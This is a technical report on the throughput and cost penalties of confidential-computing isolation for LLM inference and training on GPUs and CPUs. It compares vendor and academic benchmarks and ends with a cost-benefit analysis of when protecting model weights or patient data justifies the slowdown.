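A light load can hide almost all of the penalty. Yin and Wang measured a loss of only 1.1% on a model with about 120 billion parameters when requests arrived at a fixed rate of 1.19 per second, because the GPU had spare capacity. That result is relevant to a service with few users, but it does not show how many more users the GPU could have served. The loss also depends on prompt length. In Verma and Drean's tests of Gemma 4 31B, with eight requests at once on one B300, the loss was 22% for short prompts and answers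 but 11% for prompts of 8,192 tokens.

A slow set-up can also hide the delay that isolation adds. Zhu and colleagues found no measurable slowdown for a 70-billion-parameter model on the H100, but the model generated only 2.5 tokens per second even without isolation. Each token took about 400 milliseconds, so a two-millisecond delay would have been too small to distinguish from measurement error.

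Isolation tends to slow faster GPUs by a larger percentage, because they finish the calculations sooner while the delays between CPU and GPU stay much the same. With the same model and workload, Yin and Wang lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, though the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM. Low figures from the H100 are therefore a poor guide to the losses with standard software on Blackwell.

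Only two of the 14 combinations of load and prompt length that NVIDIA tested reached its advertised 98%, and the average loss was 3.9%. NVIDIA also lists time to first token among the metrics it collected, but doesn't report it in its results table.

### Who ran the benchmarks

Many of the authors have a commercial interest in the results. NVIDIA sells the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, Verma and Drean for Tinfoil, and Yin and Wang for Phala Network, which all offer confidential computing. Zhu and Yin also wrote their 2024 study at Phala, with funding from io.net. Schambach's co-authors include employees of Scontain, which makes the software they tested, and of the cloud provider STACKIT. Chrapek and colleagues are academics, but Intel supported their work and supplied hardware. Wang, Waqas and Smith work for Anonym, which is part of Mozilla.

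A company that sells GPUs benefits if isolation causes only a small slowdown, while one that sells a tuned service can benefit if the slowdown is large in standard software and small in its own. Tinfoil and Phala both published figures that make confidential computing look slow, which makes those results harder to dismiss as marketing.

All the Blackwell results in the table come from companies that sell this technology. The low figures are still plausible, because NVIDIA obtained them on different GPUs and models than Asad and Grunseid did, and Verma and Drean also saw penalties of about 1% with a tuned engine. But the tests relied on software that NVIDIA had helped to adapt. A customer should ask which version of the engine a provider runs and request a test with prompts and answers of realistic length.

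### From lost throughput to extra machines

To keep the same total output after losing a share *p* of throughput, a service needs

1 / (1 − *p*)

times as many machines. A loss of 3% requires 1.03 times as many, and a loss of 35% requires 1.54. A service that needs 100 GPUs without isolation would therefore need about 103 with well-tuned software but 154 with poorly tuned software. At a loss of 50%, it would need 200.

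Wang and colleagues divide the throughput gap by the lower throughput, so their percentages show how much extra capacity is needed to match the higher throughput. Their service would need 17.7% more machines for Mistral 7B and 21.1% more for Qwen3-30B. They recommend reserving an extra 15% to 25% for similar services on a single H100, and then testing with real traffic.

If an operator reserves too little capacity, users may suddenly face much longer waits. With 32 requests running on Qwen3-30B, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with isolation and 2.9 seconds without it. The isolated server had reached its limit, while the other still had some capacity left. At 40 and 50 requests, when both servers were full, the difference was only 9.7%.

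Below that limit, most users would not notice isolation. Even in Asad and Grunseid's untuned test with 64 simultaneous requests, each user received a token every 8.28 milliseconds, or about 120 per second, much faster than anyone reads. The operator, however, can serve fewer users with each GPU, though a hospital whose only GPU is idle half the time may not need another.

An organisation that argues under Article 32 of the GDPR that 54 extra GPUs per hundred would be a disproportionate cost should expect the regulator to ask why it does not use a better-tuned inference engine.

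### Workloads that keep moving data

The small slowdowns all depend on the model staying in GPU memory. Isolation still slows a service considerably when it continually moves large amounts of data between CPU and GPU. In Yin and Wang's tests on the B300, isolation cut the speed of such transfers from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second.

Some services keep several models and load each one only when someone needs it. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, simulated this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that took turns on one H100. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without isolation, which means isolation reduced it by 31% to 41%. Almost all of the difference came from loading the models, which answered equally fast once loaded. With a deadline of 40 seconds, the service completed about 50% of requests in time with isolation and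 70% without it. With a deadline of 80 seconds, it completed more than 90% in either case.

A model may also be too large for the GPU's memory. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of OPT-66B, which needs about 132 gigabytes, on an H100 with 80 gigabytes. The engine kept part of the model in CPU memory and sent it to the GPU as needed, and isolation cut throughput by up to 88.2%. At the largest loss, by the capacity formula, the service would need more than eight times as many machines. A second GPU or a smaller model would be far cheaper.

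Even when a model fits in GPU memory, that memory can fill up, because the GPU also stores a key-value cache for each conversation. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model does not have to recalculate them. When many users are active, the engine may move some caches to CPU memory and bring them back later. In one of Yin and Wang's tests on a B300, isolation raised the time to first token after such a transfer from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off the overlap between steps reduced it to 413 milliseconds, because the large transfer no longer competed with the small copies.

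PipeLLM, software by Tan and colleagues, hides the delay by encrypting data before the GPU needs it. It can predict which data to encrypt because engines move data in regular patterns, such as one layer after another. But each channel uses a counter to protect against replayed data, and every block must carry the next number in the sequence, so one wrong prediction can invalidate all the blocks encrypted after it. PipeLLM reorders requests or sends empty ones to restore the sequence. It kept the loss below 19.6% for models with 13 to 175 billion parameters, which is a large improvement but still far more than a tuned engine loses when no data has to move.

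Loading a model at start-up is easier to speed up. With vLLM's default method, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model on an isolated B300. One secure connection between a program and the GPU can use only a fraction of the link's capacity, so they split the model across eight connections opened in advance. This cut the time to 8.4 seconds. Attestation adds little to the wait. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds for a virtual machine and its GPU together, with the verifier on the same machine.

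Very large services sometimes run prefill and decode on separate servers and have to send the key-value cache from one to the other. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfer between a GPU and the network, so the data has to pass through both servers' CPUs. They did not measure the slowdown, so a customer planning such a system can't assume it will be only 1% to 3%.

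### Running a model without a GPU

Running a small model on the CPU avoids the exchanges between CPU and GPU. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on Intel server processors. On a single processor, TDX reduced performance by 5.5% to 10.7% compared with running directly on the machine, and SGX reduced it by 4.8% to 6.2%. Part of the TDX loss comes from using a virtual machine, which cloud customers usually do anyway, so the relevant loss for them is 3.0% to 7.0%.

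The overhead grew when the model ran across two processors in the same server. TDX's overhead was then 12% to 24%, partly because the processors encrypt the data they exchange, and partly because TDX ignored instructions to keep data close to the processor that uses it. SGX placed data so poorly that its overhead reached 230%. A model with 70 billion parameters needed both processors' memory, and with TDX it took more than 200 milliseconds per token, slower than the average person reads.

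A CPU produces far fewer tokens per second than a GPU, but it costs less to rent. At the cloud prices that Chrapek and colleagues used, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential CPU for small batches and short prompts. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128, and at smaller batch sizes when prompts were longer. A clinic with a small model and a few users at a time could therefore save money with a CPU, while a hospital whose doctors submit long patient files all day would probably do better with a GPU.

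## What isolation costs when models are trained

Isolation slows training more than it slows well-tuned inference. In 2026 two companies measured training on single servers with eight GPUs and found throughput losses of 10% to 32%, compared with 1% to 3% for inference after tuning. Laboratories train their largest models across thousands of GPUs, and nobody has published a measurement of isolated training at that scale.

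### What happens in a training step

A training run repeats the same step, often millions of times. Verma and Drean divide the step into three parts:

1. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of examples and makes predictions.
2. In the backward pass, the GPUs work back through the layers to calculate a gradient for each weight, a number that shows how changing the weight would affect the error. This takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.
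3. The program changes each weight slightly to reduce the error.

GPUs that train a model together exchange data during each training step. With tensor parallelism, they add up partial results in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. With data parallelism, each GPU has a complete copy of the model and processes different examples, and the GPUs average their gradients before updating the weights. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. If the experts are on different GPUs, each token's data has to travel to its experts and back.

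Delays in sending commands from the CPU to the GPU matter less in training than in inference, because a training step can last seconds, while a decode step lasts only milliseconds. On eight isolated GPUs, each kernel launch took about 31 microseconds. At that rate, 5,000 launches would take about 0.16 seconds, roughly 1% of a 14-second training step. Shorter training steps have less computation to hide this delay.

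### Two sets of measurements on eight GPUs

Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models on eight B200s with Megatron-core, NVIDIA's library for large training runs. One was a dense model, which uses all of its 41 billion parameters for every token, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion.

Verma and Drean fine-tuned two open models with another NVIDIA tool, NeMo AutoModel. They ran Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s and Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s, and trained each model in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with

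*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

and trains only *B* and *A*, which are much smaller. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. If *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, they have 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many.

Asad and Grunseid report extra time per step, and Verma and Drean report lost throughput. The table converts both to the same measures, and its last column shows how long a 30-day run would take with isolation.

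| Training run | Hardware | Step time with and without isolation | Increase in step time | Throughput lost | A 30-day run takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts, 43 billion parameters (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | 2.40 and 2.16 seconds | 11% | 10% | 33 days |
| Dense, 41 billion, 16-bit (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | 15.8 and 13.95 seconds | 13% | 12% | 34 days |
| Dense, 41 billion, 8-bit (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | 18.0 and 14.5 seconds | 24% | 19% | 37 days |
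| Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning (Verma and Drean) | Eight H200s | Not reported | 22% | 18.0% | 37 days |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning (Verma and Drean) | Eight B300s | Not reported | 27% | 21.0% | 38 days |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA (Verma and Drean) | Eight B300s | Not reported | 42% | 29.7% | 43 days |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA (Verma and Drean) | Eight H200s | Not reported | 48% | 32.3% | 44 days |

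Verma and Drean ran each test once with isolation and once without, and took the median speed over 80 to 100 steps in most cases. They name the recipes they used, so others can repeat the tests. Nobody outside Confidential.ai can repeat Asad and Grunseid's runs exactly, because the models are private.

Engineers use 8-bit arithmetic to speed up training, but here it was slower than 16-bit even without isolation. Asad and Grunseid say isolation slowed 8-bit training more because 8-bit arithmetic shortens the calculations but not the exchanges between GPUs, so the exchanges take up a larger share of each step. Their figures do not fit this, because the 8-bit step was longer. Isolation also added 3.5 seconds to the 8-bit step and only 1.85 seconds to the 16-bit step, although their explanation depends on the GPUs exchanging the same amount of data in both. Their advice to use 16-bit arithmetic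 for isolated training is still sound for this model, since 16-bit was faster in every case.

### Why the losses differ

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole loss to encrypted traffic between GPUs. They measured that encryption makes an all-reduce exchange take about 19% longer. For this alone to lengthen the whole step by 13%, all-reduces would have to fill about 70% of it, with no calculation going on at the same time. Dividing every layer among eight GPUs produces a lot of traffic, but other delays probably contributed.

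Gemma lost 18% and 32% on the H200, about as much as Llama lost on the B300. Link encryption cannot have caused the losses on the H200, which does not have it. The fixed delay on each exchange, which affects both generations, could account for part of these losses.

The loss of multicast also slows Blackwell. Without isolation, the NVSwitch can add up the GPUs' partial results. On an isolated Blackwell server, the switch is outside the trusted boundary and cannot read the data, so the GPUs have to send more data to one another and do the additions themselves. Verma and Drean write that Hopper avoids this problem because its switch is inside the boundary. However, NVIDIA's release notes (2025) list the multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU mode too.

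Verma and Drean explain the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning by the amount of useful work in each step. LoRA does less arithmetic but needs much the same coordination. If isolation adds a fixed time *k* to a step that would otherwise take *t*, and *p* is the share of throughput lost, then

*k* / *t* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

For Llama, *k*/*t* is 0.42 with LoRA and 0.27 with full fine-tuning. If *k* is the same in both, a full fine-tuning step must take about 1.6 times as long as a LoRA step. This is close to the ratio of 1.5 expected from the amount of computation. If the forward pass is one unit of work, the backward pass is two, one to carry the error back through the layers and one to calculate the gradients of the weights. LoRA skips nearly all of the gradient calculation, so it does about two units of work where full fine-tuning does three. For Gemma, the measured losses imply a ratio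 of 2.2, so a fixed delay cannot be the whole explanation.

The amount of useful work per step may also explain part of the gap between the two companies. Asad and Grunseid's dense model had long steps that kept the GPUs busy, and they used software designed for large runs. The names of the Llama recipes suggest that Verma and Drean trained on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Its short passages would give the GPUs less to do in each step. Nobody has run the same model and recipe with both sets of software, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributes.

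### What the extra time costs

If each step takes 1.13 times as long, an organisation that rents GPUs by the hour pays $1.13 million for a run that would have cost $1 million, and a 30-day run finishes about four days late. The organisation could rent about 13% more GPUs to meet the original deadline, but it might need even more because adding GPUs also adds exchanges between them.

Isolation adds little to the cost of a small fine-tuning job. If the hospital's run takes ten hours on eight GPUs, at an assumed $4 per GPU per hour, it would cost $320 without isolation. At the largest loss in the table, the run would take 14.8 hours and cost about $473. The extra $153 is probably less than the hospital would pay an engineer to set up attestation.

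Isolation can also force a customer to rent more GPUs than it needs. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support*, a guide for confidential containers, requires a customer that uses several linked GPUs to assign all the GPUs on the server to one protected virtual machine. A customer that needs three GPUs may therefore have to pay for eight.

In 2025, long runs on Hopper could also crash when an encryption counter ran out. The counter on each encrypted channel must never repeat a value under the same key, and according to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the eight-GPU mode could not replace its keys while running. The workaround was to restart the virtual machine, which gives it new keys, so a training team would have to save the model regularly and plan for restarts. According to the same notes, one version of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, could slow programs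 in this mode by up to 10%. Verma and Drean used a later version.

### The slower route between servers

A large training run also needs a network between servers. Training clusters normally use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one computer read or write another's memory with little work for either CPU. With NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA, the network card can access GPU memory directly. *The Life of a Token* (2026), which describes the technology behind language models, explains that this avoids copying data through the server's main memory, which can become a bottleneck when training on fast networks. Red Hat (2025) promotes the same technique as a way to speed up training.

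Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, because the network card is outside the trusted boundary and must not read a GPU's unencrypted memory. An operations guide from NVIDIA (2025) lists the feature as unsupported. NVIDIA's release notes put it among the functions that are "incompatible" with confidential mode, and not in the separate list of those that a later release might enable. Gradients therefore have to take a longer route:

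1. The first GPU encrypts them and writes them to a bounce buffer.
2. The CPU in that server decrypts them inside the confidential virtual machine.
3. Software encrypts them again for the network and sends them to the second server.
4. The second server's CPU decrypts them, encrypts them for its own GPU and places them in another bounce buffer.
5. The second GPU fetches and decrypts them.

NVIDIA states that its confidential containers do not secure networks or storage outside the protected hardware, so customers have to encrypt network traffic themselves. They also have to encrypt checkpoints, the copies of the model that a training program regularly saves to disk. If these were unencrypted, the operator could copy the model without attacking the TEE.

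Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted path between a CPU and a GPU, but did not test transfers between servers. Their figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose 16 servers train the 41-billion-parameter model, and each server has a complete copy of it spread over eight GPUs. At two bytes per gradient, each GPU holds 10.25 gigabytes of gradients. The usual way to average them is a ring all-reduce, in which GPUs pass pieces of the data around a ring, first to add them up and then to share the totals. With *m* servers, *G* gigabytes of gradients per GPU and a transfer rate of *r* gigabytes per second, sending takes

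*t* = 2*G*(*m* − 1) / (*mr*)

In this example, each GPU sends 19.2 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second network link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so direct transfers would take about 0.4 seconds. At 10 gigabytes per second, they would take 1.9 seconds. The extra 1.5 seconds would add about 10% to an isolated step of 15.8 seconds.

The true figure could be higher or lower. Each GPU also receives as much data as it sends, and Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core at a time handles encryption for each GPU. If that core has to process the sent and received data in turn, the extra time rises to about 3.5 seconds, or 22% of the step. Encrypting the data again for the network would add more time. But training software can send some gradients while the backward pass is still calculating others, which would hide part of the delay.

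A permanent solution would need TDISP support in both the GPU and the network card. Asad and Grunseid expect that direct transfers could then take place inside the trusted boundary, but the hardware and drivers they tested did not yet support this.

### The 2025 study of data-parallel training

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports far larger slowdowns. On four GPUs, a training step with isolation took 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and about 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2 XL. On eight GPUs, it took about 16 times as long on average and 81.8 times as long for GPT-2 XL.

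All the tests took place within one server, despite the word "distributed" in the title. The researchers emulated the encryption between GPUs because NVIDIA had not released a driver that let several isolated GPUs work together with encrypted links. They wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' computing cores. With these programs, the times for language models differed from those on a real isolated H100 by 1.3% on average. But that comparison used a single GPU, so it did not test traffic between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown.

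Blackwell's built-in link encryption adds far less time than the emulated results suggest. Asad and Grunseid measured 13% extra time on eight real B200s, although they used a different model and divided the work differently. The emulated results are therefore a poor predictor of the slowdown on current hardware.

The study is more useful for showing why the number of exchanges matters. In a ring of *n* GPUs, each all-reduce takes 2(*n* − 1) rounds, and in every round each GPU encrypts one block and decrypts another. With *k* all-reduces per step, each GPU performs

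4*k*(*n* − 1)

encryptions and decryptions. On four GPUs, this comes to 60 for ResNet-50, an image model with five all-reduces per step, and 1,704 for GPT-2 XL, which has 142. GPT-2 XL also processed only one example per GPU at a time, so it had little computation to set against these exchanges.

Lee and colleagues reduced the slowdown by collecting gradients into larger groups before sending them. On two GPUs, the number of transfers for GPT-2 XL fell from 145 to 9. Encrypting each transfer took 1.6 times as long, so total encryption time fell by about 90%. With the same setting on four GPUs, they report a remaining slowdown of 3.03 times. But they also state that this setting made isolated training 7.31 times faster, which would leave a slowdown of about 5.7 times, so the 3.03 figure is uncertain. The same approach should help on real hardware, where each exchange has a fixed delay.

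The researchers also tested sharded training, which divides the weights among the GPUs instead of giving each one a full copy. On two GPUs, isolation made it 21% slower, a much smaller slowdown than in ordinary data-parallel training with default settings. They give no measurements for more than eight GPUs, but expect CPU encryption to become the main bottleneck once data has to travel between servers.

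### Vera Rubin and frontier-scale training

Vera Rubin NVL72 should reduce this problem for medium-sized runs, because its 72 GPUs can exchange data over encrypted NVLink without using the network. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims "near-native performance" for the whole rack, but gives no training figures and notes that results depend on the workload. NVIDIA's detailed benchmark from July 2026 covers only inference on an eight-GPU Blackwell server, and a newer post from September, listed on NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* page, is also about inference.

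Faster links may not reduce the penalty. According to specifications reported by VentureBeat, Rubin has twice the NVLink bandwidth per GPU of the previous Blackwell rack, but 2.5 times the computing speed for 4-bit inference. If the calculations in training speed up by a similar ratio, GPUs will spend a larger share of each training step exchanging data.

The largest training runs need many racks. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reports that Google's Vera Rubin service can connect up to 80,000 GPUs on one site. That is more than 1,100 racks, and data has to cross a network to move between them. As of early December 2026, nobody has published independent measurements of isolated training on Vera Rubin, or any measurements of isolated training across several servers. The losses of 10% to 32% are therefore evidence about one server, and nobody outside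 the companies involved can say how much isolation would slow training at a frontier laboratory.

A laboratory can run a short trial to measure how much isolation slows training. The steps in a training run are similar, so a hundred or so with isolation and a hundred without should give a reasonable estimate. The trial has to use the planned number of servers, because tests on one server leave out the network.

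### When training needs isolation

A laboratory that trains in its own data centre has the weakest case for isolation. It already controls the hypervisor and the building, so it has no outside operator to exclude. Isolation can still protect the weights from a dishonest administrator or an intruder who gains an administrator's privileges. It may work better there than in a cloud, because the laboratory's own guards can prevent the physical attacks that chip makers do not design their chips to resist.

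Isolation is expensive, however. If a training run costs $100 million, taking 13% longer would add $13 million, not counting any network delay. The laboratory's engineers would also lose the profiling tools they use to speed up training. The same money could pay for more guards, stricter access controls and a rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights. The EU's code of practice allows such alternatives if they protect the weights equally well.

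The laboratory also has to protect the weights after training, often in many more places. In the blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 argues that a laboratory's security depends on its least secure chip and data centre. If so, a laboratory that trains in one guarded building and then serves the model from rented machines around the world should isolate the rented machines first. This would also slow computing less than isolating training, since tuned inference loses only a few percent of its throughput.

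For training on rented machines, the decision depends on what a theft would cost. If *C* is the cost of the run, *x* the fraction of extra time, *L* the loss from a theft, and *q* the amount by which isolation lowers the probability of one, isolation pays for itself when

*qL* > *xC*

For a $1 million run with 13% extra time, the right-hand side is $130,000. If stolen weights would cost the company $50 million, isolation has to lower the chance of theft by 0.26 percentage points to break even. Nobody has good figures for *q*, and a determined operator can defeat current TEEs. But a reduction of that size is plausible where the main danger is an intruder or one dishonest employee. The calculation leaves out the setup cost, which matters more for small runs.

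The case for isolation is even clearer for the hospital, because its training data consists of patient records, the run fits on one server, and the extra computing costs a few hundred dollars at most. The hospital would struggle to convince a regulator that this expense was disproportionate under Article 32 of the GDPR.

Joint training on several owners' data, which Gu and colleagues list among the uses of isolated GPUs, can justify the largest slowdown. Five hospitals that may not show one another their records cannot simply run the same training program without isolation. Isolated training should therefore be compared with training five weaker models or none, and even a run that took twice as long could be worthwhile.

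The five hospitals would still need to choose the server's operator carefully. If one of them hosted it, that hospital would have physical access to the other four hospitals' data while the program ran, and a reason to look at it. An independent host would be safer. The hospitals should also test the finished model for memorised records before anyone receives a copy.
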